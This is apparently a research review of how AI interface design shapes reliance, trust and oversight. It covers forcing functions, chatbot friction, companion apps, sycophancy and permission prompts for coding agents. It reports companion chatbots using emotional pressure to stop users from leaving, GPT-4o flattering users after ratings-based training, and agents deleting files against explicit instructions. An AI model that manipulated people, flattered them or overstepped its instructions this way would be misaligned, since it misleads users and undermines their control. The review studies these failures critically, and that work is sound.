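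In the study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one showed them only on request, one after the participant had made a first decision, and one after a 30-second wait.

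| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing ones. More under-reliance may therefore have cancelled out the benefit of less over-reliance. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

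The experiment is often cited as evidence of a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated these designs slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences were not significant. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked or trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

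Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. With forcing, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the groups. But the evidence for unequal benefits is fairly weak, because when the AI was wrong, both groups chose the right ingredient far more often with forcing (29% instead of 8% for high scorers, and 26% instead of 9% for low scorers). Only the high scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

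Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on longer work. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. The control group only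 clicked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question. The difference between the two was significant, but neither differed significantly from the "Proceed" button. Participants nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful. In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group appears less accurate than the control group. That analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either question is better than none.

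### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built friction into every turn of a conversation. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each of six friction designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without a chatbot. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. Participants rated their sense of owning the text at 2.0 out of 5 when they used the ordinary chatbot.

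| Design | Constraint | How some participants adapted | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt | Padded the prompt with repeated letters or pasted in earlier replies | 1.92 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the model replies | Gave their own view, then had the model develop it | 1.04 |
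| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | Asked for shorter replies | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears after 15 seconds, until the user unlocks it again | Asked for single sentences, or wrote the text themselves | 1.21 |
| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence | Split the task into small questions | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | The model replies only with questions | Used the questions to develop an argument | 2.25 |

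All six designs increased workload and time. The ordinary chatbot took 3.2 minutes on average, and Think Multiplier, the slowest design, added 3.4 minutes. One participant said that writing 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off". Elenchus frustrated a participant who already knew what they wanted to argue and was looking for supporting facts.

To test memory, people did some arithmetic and then tried to reproduce what they had written. Their recall averaged 0.38 out of 1 for text written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for text written alone. Every friction design except User Echo improved recall significantly, but only Less is More and Elenchus made people significantly better at picking out their own sentence from altered versions. Chen and Gero suggest that User Echo helped less because the model could still supply finished prose to copy after the user's first contribution.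 Asking for a guess first may therefore do little for memory if a complete answer follows.

Writing without a chatbot was faster on average than using any of the six designs, and it gave participants the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. Someone who cares mainly about speed, ownership and recall, and has only a paragraph to write, would do better without one. The researchers didn't grade the paragraphs, so the study can't show whether friction improved the writing enough to justify the extra time.

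### Contributing or just waiting

People made to wait for an answer may look at their phones instead of thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to require a contribution instead of a delay. In the study, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week using four research summaries. Some had an ordinary chatbot, and some had no AI. Others started with a tutor that offered guidance, and later got access to a mode that would write text for them. One group got this mode once their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. In another group, each person got it after the same amount of time as someone in the first group.

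Everyone then checked eight passages about the same research without AI. Half of the passages contained a flaw.

| Average | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by contributing | Unlocked by timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time writing | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min |
| Time checking | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
| Total time | 45.5 min | 45.4 min | 47.9 min |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |

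People who had to contribute first were faster at checking the passages than the other two groups, but they did not find more flaws. Every group noticed only about half. Those who had contributed correctly classified 90% of the flaws they noticed, compared with 78% for users of the ordinary chatbot. But the share of all flawed passages that they both noticed and classified correctly was not significantly higher.

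Su and colleagues think the early effort may have helped people understand the material better. Or people who had spent longer on the essay may have hurried through the rest, since the total time was almost the same. If so, hurrying did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

The comparison with the timer is less reliable. The researchers recruited that group later, and 34 of its 94 members finished their essays without ever getting the writing mode, 14 of them because of a software fault. Most people in both restricted groups sent most of their messages to the tutor. The lower share of copied text may therefore be due as much to the tutor as to the delay.

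Working alone first can also lead to worse work when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read conflicting documents and wrote a reasoned decision. With 30 minutes, people who started without a language model wrote better essays than those who had one from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had one from the start did better. An interface that makes users think first could therefore hurt an employee with a deadline, even if it helps a student with more time.

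### Students who go elsewhere

The case for making users think first is clearest in education, because a student who copies a correct answer may learn nothing from it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 harmed the students' later performance when they worked without it, but a version instructed to give hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

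A hint-giving tutor is useful only if students keep using it. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four AI assistants. Two answered briefly without giving complete solutions, and two only asked guiding questions. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their code 3.5 out of 5 for helping them finish the tasks, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. Perhaps questions are more annoying when the assistant clearly has enough information to answer.

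Twenty of the 132 students said they had also used another chatbot, most often because the assigned one didn't give enough help. The share was 23% in the group with the lowest ratings and 9% to 15% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures rely on students admitting it in a study that told them to use the assigned chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a university teacher reports the same problem with a tutor he or she built to ask questions, used by about fifteen students. It worked very well for students willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

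One response is to make the friction optional. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant with a "See Solution" button that turned the restrictions off. Students pressed it for reasons including time pressure, curiosity, a lack of self-control and wanting help with the problem. With such a button, teachers can at least see when students bypass the restrictions, which they couldn't if the students used another company's chatbot instead. But optional friction doesn't protect students who turn it off whenever the work gets hard.

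### Checkpoints that people can click through

A checkpoint stops a tool from continuing until the user approves its work. Islam, Sami and colleagues (*Usable Is Not Enough*, 2026) built three checkpoints into CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers find and summarise the published studies on a question. The researcher has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and approve the final report.

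After about 15 minutes with CoSLR, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average rating was 3.0 out of 5, but 22 gave a 4 or 5. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30).

This result shows that many people can go through mandatory checkpoints and still say they would trust unchecked output, but it doesn't show that the checkpoints failed. Everyone had the same checkpoints, so Islam and colleagues could not compare different designs or test the effect of having none. They also did not observe whether people checked anything. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond what the checkpoints already required.

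A researcher can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation, without reading anything. Permission prompts for agents have the same weakness. Islam and colleagues propose stricter checks where a mistake would matter most, such as having the researcher open a cited source or compare particular claims with the evidence. The strictness would depend on the risk at each stage, not on how experienced the user is, because they found no clear difference in trust between researchers and other participants.

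### When friction is worth its cost

A rough calculation shows why friction should depend on the stakes:

delay per mistake avoided = delay per answer ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × fall in over-reliance)

Suppose a 30-second wait reduces over-reliance by 16 percentage points, as the forcing designs did on average in the meal experiment. Users would then wait about 12 minutes for each mistake they avoid if a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong, and about an hour if only 5% are. Waiting that long is worthwhile to avoid the wrong dose of a medicine, but not to avoid a clumsy sentence in an email.

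The calculation leaves out right answers that people reject. If forcing lowered accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right, as the meal averages suggest, using it on every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time would make users about 4 points less accurate overall. Forcing on every answer therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the purpose is learning or the rare mistakes are very serious.

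Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The software would then need to predict which answers are doubtful and which users would benefit. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that adjust their help, finds that fixed rules are easy to inspect but fail when conditions change. Policies learned from data can suit individual users better, but their behavior is harder to predict.

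Adding friction only for certain tasks avoids some of this difficulty. The tenant needs none when she asks for a politer letter, because she can read the result and judge it. Before the letter cites a legal deadline, the software could have her open the official page and enter the number of days she finds there. That takes a minute or two, and unlike a confirmation button, it requires her to look at the evidence.

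## Human-like presentation, features that prolong use, and rating buttons

Steps that make people stop and think also make a chatbot less pleasant to use. Many chat products have features with the opposite effect, such as a friendly voice or an offer of more help at the end of a reply. These features can put people at ease and save them effort, but they can also create unwarranted trust in the model and keep people talking longer than they meant to.

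### Cues that make software seem like a person

After shortening the tenant's letter, a chatbot could display "Letter shortened to one page". Many would instead write something like "I've shortened your letter, and I'm sorry you're going through this", which suggests that someone made the edit and feels sorry for her. A name, a human voice or a typing indicator strengthens this impression. Typing indicators are the moving dots that messaging apps display while another person is writing, although in a chatbot they also show that the software is still working. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, also list memory of past conversations and phrases such as "I'm here for you".

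People respond socially to human-like cues even when they know they are using a program, as Weizenbaum noticed with ELIZA. Some people are probably more susceptible than others. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research that links loneliness and a wish for social connection to seeing AI as human-like.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier studies in which human-like agents led people to disclose more data, trust the machine more and comply with it more often. In the study on trust, by Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. The car had all three at once, so the study can't show which of them increased trust. All the cited studies predate ChatGPT.

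A friendly voice sounds the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the trust it creates is poorly calibrated. Human-like wording can still help, as first-person hedges did in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

### Text and voice over four weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether a more human-like chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal tasks, non-personal tasks or open-ended conversation, with about 109 people in each of the nine combinations. Participants received $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use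 and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The first version of the trial paper, from March 2025, reported that people using voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned format or topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

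Only the format and topic were randomly assigned, so only the results about those are evidence of cause and effect. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or loneliness may have led people to chat more. The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that an engaging voice is harmless, since the trial could have missed a small effect or one that takes longer than a month to appear. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how participants would have fared without one.

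### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

People on the two-week break became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations. This is roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a point where 54% are lonelier than they are. Two weeks after people went back to using AI, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. During the break, the two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

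The effect is small and the evidence for it is not very strong. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study planned to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers departed from their preregistered analysis, although that analysis gave similar estimates. One in five participants didn't finish the two-week phase. Those on the long break could earn an $80 bonus for keeping to it, compared with $5.71 for the others, and everyone knew how long they had to abstain.

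If the effect is real, human-like cues may have little to do with it. Of the participants, 84% used AI mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants said they asked other people during the break for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An employee who asks a colleague about a spreadsheet may end up having lunch with him. She would have no need to ask him if software answered her question, whether it was a plain search box or a chatbot with a name and a warm voice.

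Surveys can show how common AI companionship is but can't establish its effects. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

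Other research makes it plausible that loneliness often comes first. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes a study in which students were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely or in a bad mood. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time. This fits the trial by Fang and colleagues, where heavy users were lonelier but the assigned version made no clear difference.

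### Follow-up offers, notifications and goodbyes

Many chatbots end a reply by offering to do something else. This can be useful, for example when a chatbot offers to check the deadline for returning a deposit and the tenant hadn't thought of it. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that chatbots often offer a choice of next steps and rarely suggest that users question the answer they have just received. Notifications can restart a conversation after the user has left. A companion app can word them as messages from a character, which may be harder to ignore than an ordinary alert.

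Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer ongoing conversations with a simulated friend, partner or fictional character. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives them a financial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues examined how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. Across three collections of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

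The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations with six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out" and recorded the reply, 200 times for each app. Two coders judged whether the reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. (The abstract applies the 37% to all 1,200 farewells, but with Flourish included the figure is 31%.)

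De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some apps actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. Their audit shows what the apps did but not why. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a model playing a possessive character may plead with the user even if nobody designed it to increase use. Flourish's replies suggest that the company can still prevent this.

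A follow-up experiment tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 companion, and then send a farewell. Jessie's reply depended on the participant's group. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 s | 0.2 |
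| Wanted "to say one more thing" first | 98 s | 3.6 |
| Grabbed the user's arm, in role-play | 63 s | 1.6 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 55 s | 1.5 |
| Objected that the user was leaving already | 43 s | 1.0 |
| Begged the user not to leave | 42 s | 0.9 |

All five kinds of pressure made people stay longer and write more than the plain goodbye did. Replies were randomly assigned, so this is good evidence of cause and effect. The abstract's claim that pressure raised engagement "by up to 14×" evidently refers to messages, which almost nobody sent after the plain goodbye. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. One conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show whether people who use an app every day stay longer or learn to ignore the pressure.

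When the chatbot hinted that it had something left to say, people stayed because they were curious. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after saying they wanted to leave. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, after the chatbot had tried to restrain them.

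In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would quit the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people longest, yet only 4% of those who replied to the hint reacted negatively. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would probably miss the most effective kind.

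### How a thumbs-up can change the model

Most chat products let the user rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can use these ratings to find faults and to train later versions of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score usually combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and likely to please users.

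A simplified version with two signals shows how ratings can change the outcome:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × expected user rating

Here w is the weight on ratings, from 0 to 1. Suppose the tenant asks whether her letter is ready to send. An honest reply that says it sounds threatening scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for expected rating. A flattering reply that calls it perfect scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.82 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, so training favours it.

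On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that adding them, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse.

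Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to please people should do well on all of these.

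Over the following weekend, OpenAI saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT sends to the model, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had the training data, but its account is an early assessment, not an experiment, and it did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. The account is therefore good evidence that ratings were used in training and that the model became sycophantic, but weaker evidence of how much of the change the ratings caused.

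A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply. When the tenant rates her letter, she can't yet know how her landlord will react to it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. An interface could help by asking the tenant a week later whether the letter had worked, or by having separate buttons for "correct" and "pleasant to read". Later ratings would still have limits, since some people may remain satisfied with a chatbot that always agrees with them. OpenAI also decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when user tests looked good.

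### Reminders, disclosure and limits for minors

A plain goodbye is the best-supported remedy for pressure at the end of a conversation. In the experiment with Jessie, people who received a plain goodbye left after 16 seconds on average, even though the button for continuing was just as easy to use.

Evidence for break reminders is less direct. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that taking a break from AI can reduce loneliness slightly, but its participants gave up AI for two weeks, used software that enforced the break, and were paid for completing it. A message users can dismiss with one click would probably do much less. A reminder tied to long sessions would also miss someone who talks to an AI companion for 40 minutes every night.

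A notice that the chatbot is software prevents people from mistaking it for a person, but it probably won't stop them from treating it like one. The participants who apologised to Jessie or offered to come back later had been told they were talking to an AI companion. Repeating the notice might make the conversation feel less personal for a while, or the notice might become as easy to ignore as the standing one that a model can make mistakes. Either way, the chatbot would still say the same things when someone tries to leave.

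Age-based modes give minors different defaults, such as stricter limits on romantic role-play. They work only if the company knows which users are minors. Users can lie about their birth dates, and software that estimates age from behaviour misclassifies some minors and some adults. For example, if 100 of 1,000 users are minors, software that recognises 90% of minors but misclassifies 5% of adults would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and leave 10 minors in the adult version. The misclassified adults may have to give up some privacy by showing identification to regain access.

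Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. It offered them other formats, including Stories, in which the user makes choices in a guided piece of fiction. This changes the interface itself, because these users no longer have an endless conversation to prolong. It removes the risk on Character.AI for every minor the company identifies, but the benefit also depends on what they do next. Some may see more of their friends, while others may switch to another chatbot, as some students did when a tutoring assistant wouldn't give them answers.

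### What the law requires on the screen

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers any AI system that interacts directly with people.

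| Law | Who must see the notice | What it must tell them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | They are interacting with AI |
| SB 243 | The same minors, at least every three hours of continuing use | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human |
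| SB 243 | Users of any companion platform | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| Article 50 | Anyone interacting with the system, unless it is obviously AI | They are interacting with an AI system |

SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes showing them how to reach a crisis service (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The law firm Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, so companies may prefer to display the notice to everyone.

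An earlier version of the bill required the three-hour reminder for all users, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging increased use. The final law limits the repeated reminder to users known to be minors and omits the second requirement, so its notices don't address the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded at the end of conversations.

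In July 2026 the EU delayed some parts of the AI Act, but not the Article 50 duty to tell people they are dealing with AI (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, though the marking need not be visible to users. The deadline for marking is 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before 2 August, while newer ones had to comply from the start (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Article 50 doesn't require break reminders.

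### The argument against chat as the default

Besides objecting to particular cues and tactics, Ghosh, Venkit and their colleagues argue that many harms follow from making a general-purpose chatbot the standard way to use AI. A search engine lists several sources, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer and leaves out the alternatives. Because the answer comes in a conversation, people tend to treat it as coming from a competent partner and cooperate instead of challenging it.

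The same window also serves every purpose, so someone who opens it for help with homework may gradually begin to confide in it. The chatbot's agreeable replies keep the conversation going. The paper argues that, over time, people get less practice at forming their own judgements and come to expect other relationships to be equally easy. It also lists wider harms, including lost jobs and the electricity and water that data centres use.

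Ghosh and colleagues prefer tools for particular tasks, with sliders, editors and other visible controls, and conversation as an optional extra. They would build AI into existing software as separate parts that people could inspect and replace, each with clear inputs and outputs. They suggest that any remaining chatbots offer several answers to questions that have no single right one. They also want governments to favour such designs when buying software.

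Their paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test these alternatives. The claim that conversation discourages people from challenging an answer has some support, since participants stayed polite to Jessie and reviewed answers less carefully after answering an assistant's questions. The claim about relationships is weaker, because the research they cite links heavy companion use to lower well-being without showing which causes the other. Some of the harms would remain without chat interfaces. A model controlled with sliders also needs a data centre, and the authors acknowledge that rising electricity costs are not unique to chatbots.

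The evidence on companion apps also suggests that the design of each product matters more than the chat format. Flourish, for example, is a chatbot that let people leave. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had the same chat window as the version before it, and OpenAI removed most of the sycophancy without changing the interface.

### The case for warm conversation

Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversational interfaces benefit language learners, people with certain disabilities and others who find ordinary software hard to use, but they object to making chat the default for everyone.

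A friendly chatbot may also make people more willing to ask for help. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the young people had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Someone who is behind with her rent may be too ashamed to tell a friend but willing to tell a chatbot. This could help her if the chatbot directs her to a debt adviser, but a sycophantic one might assure her that the landlord is to blame.

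The evidence on whether chatbots relieve loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion made people less lonely because they felt heard. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week study of nearly 300 first-year students, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a chatbot designed to be warm and supportive, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The two findings could both be true if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly but doesn't reduce it over two weeks.

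An interface that helped lonely students find someone to text would probably help them more than a warmer chatbot would. But a person who is anxious at three in the morning may have nobody to text. Ghosh and colleagues report that carefully designed mental health chatbots can provide limited benefits when they have a narrow purpose, follow an established form of therapy and make clear that they don't replace human care.

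## Approving, following and undoing what an agent does

An agent can act before the user has anything to read, so besides displaying an answer, its interface has to let the user set limits on the work, see enough of it to step in, and undo actions that went wrong.

### One task, from instruction to undo

Suppose the tenant is now arguing with her landlord about the deposit and gives an agent access to a folder of photos, letters and receipts. She types: "Tidy this folder, delete the duplicates and email my landlord a short report on the condition of the flat. Leave out anything about my finances."

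| Stage | What the interface might show | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Her own words | What the agent will count as a duplicate |
| Plan | "Find duplicates, sort by date, write report, send" | Which files each step will affect |
| Permission prompt | "Delete 14 files?" | Whether one of the 14 is the only copy of a photo |
| Progress | "Sorting photos, 60 of 112" | Whether the photos are going to the right places |
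| Result | "I've tidied the folder and sent the report" | What else the agent did along the way |
| Undo | A button that restores the files | Whether the landlord has already read the email |

The software passes the last sentence of her request to the model as text, like everything else she typed, and does not enforce it as a limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 of which described actual harm. In 56 of the 290, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the context window, as early turns can in a long chat.

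A plan gives the user an early chance to catch a misunderstanding, and people seem to use it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with, since a plan states a whole approach and a permission request usually concerns one routine command.

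Approving an agent's plan decides less about what the agent will do than it appears to. Coding agents often write a task list and describe their next steps in prose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 535 sessions and found an average agreement of only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lists mostly restated the user's request in smaller parts, while the prose came later and dealt with details of the code. If the tenant approves "delete duplicates", she has approved an aim, and the agent has yet to choose which files to delete.

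### Approval fatigue

With a permission prompt, the user decides just before the agent acts, when the exact command is known. But after many prompts, users tend to approve without reading, which is called approval fatigue. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each as the number of approvals grew. By August the approval rate was 97%.

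A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests deserve approval. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, only 0.3%, or about one in 310, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse. But this rarity also makes careful reading hard to keep up. Someone who had to approve every action would typically click through hundreds of ordinary ones between two that could do lasting damage.

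Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers in a practice coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people at work may do better. People who click quickly would reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the decline.

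People's own accounts are more flattering, though they admit to some carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they hadn't expected (63.6%). One interviewee described reading nothing while working to a three-hour deadline.

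Zhong and colleagues found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information (six reports involved both). Better wording can't help users who have turned the prompts off, though bad wording may be one reason they did. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a script of several lines, with error handling and a final check, when "replace 'hello' in this file" would have been more informative.

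Public reports can't establish how often agents damage files, because people don't file complaints about sessions that went well. The 80 cases also don't show that approval prompts would have prevented the damage, since the people involved might have approved the same actions one at a time.

### What each design settles in advance

Asking about every action is one of several ways to divide decisions between the user, the software and the time before the task starts.

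| Design | What the tenant sees | What is settled in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | A prompt before each change | Little, perhaps that reading is allowed | She stops reading the prompts |
| Approval per session | One prompt for each kind of action | Later actions of that kind | A later deletion is one she would have refused |
| Approval per plan | A list of steps before work begins | The general approach | The agent departs from the plan, or the list hides a detail |
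| Sandbox | A prompt only when the agent needs something outside it | Which folders and websites the agent can reach | The agent ruins files inside the boundary |
| User-written rules | A settings page, then prompts where she chose "ask" | Every kind of action she set to "allow" or "never" | A rule is too broad, or she leaves everything at "ask" |
| Automated review | Usually nothing, sometimes a notice of a blocked action | The reviewing model's instructions, mostly written by the company | The reviewer misses a harmful action or blocks a useful one |

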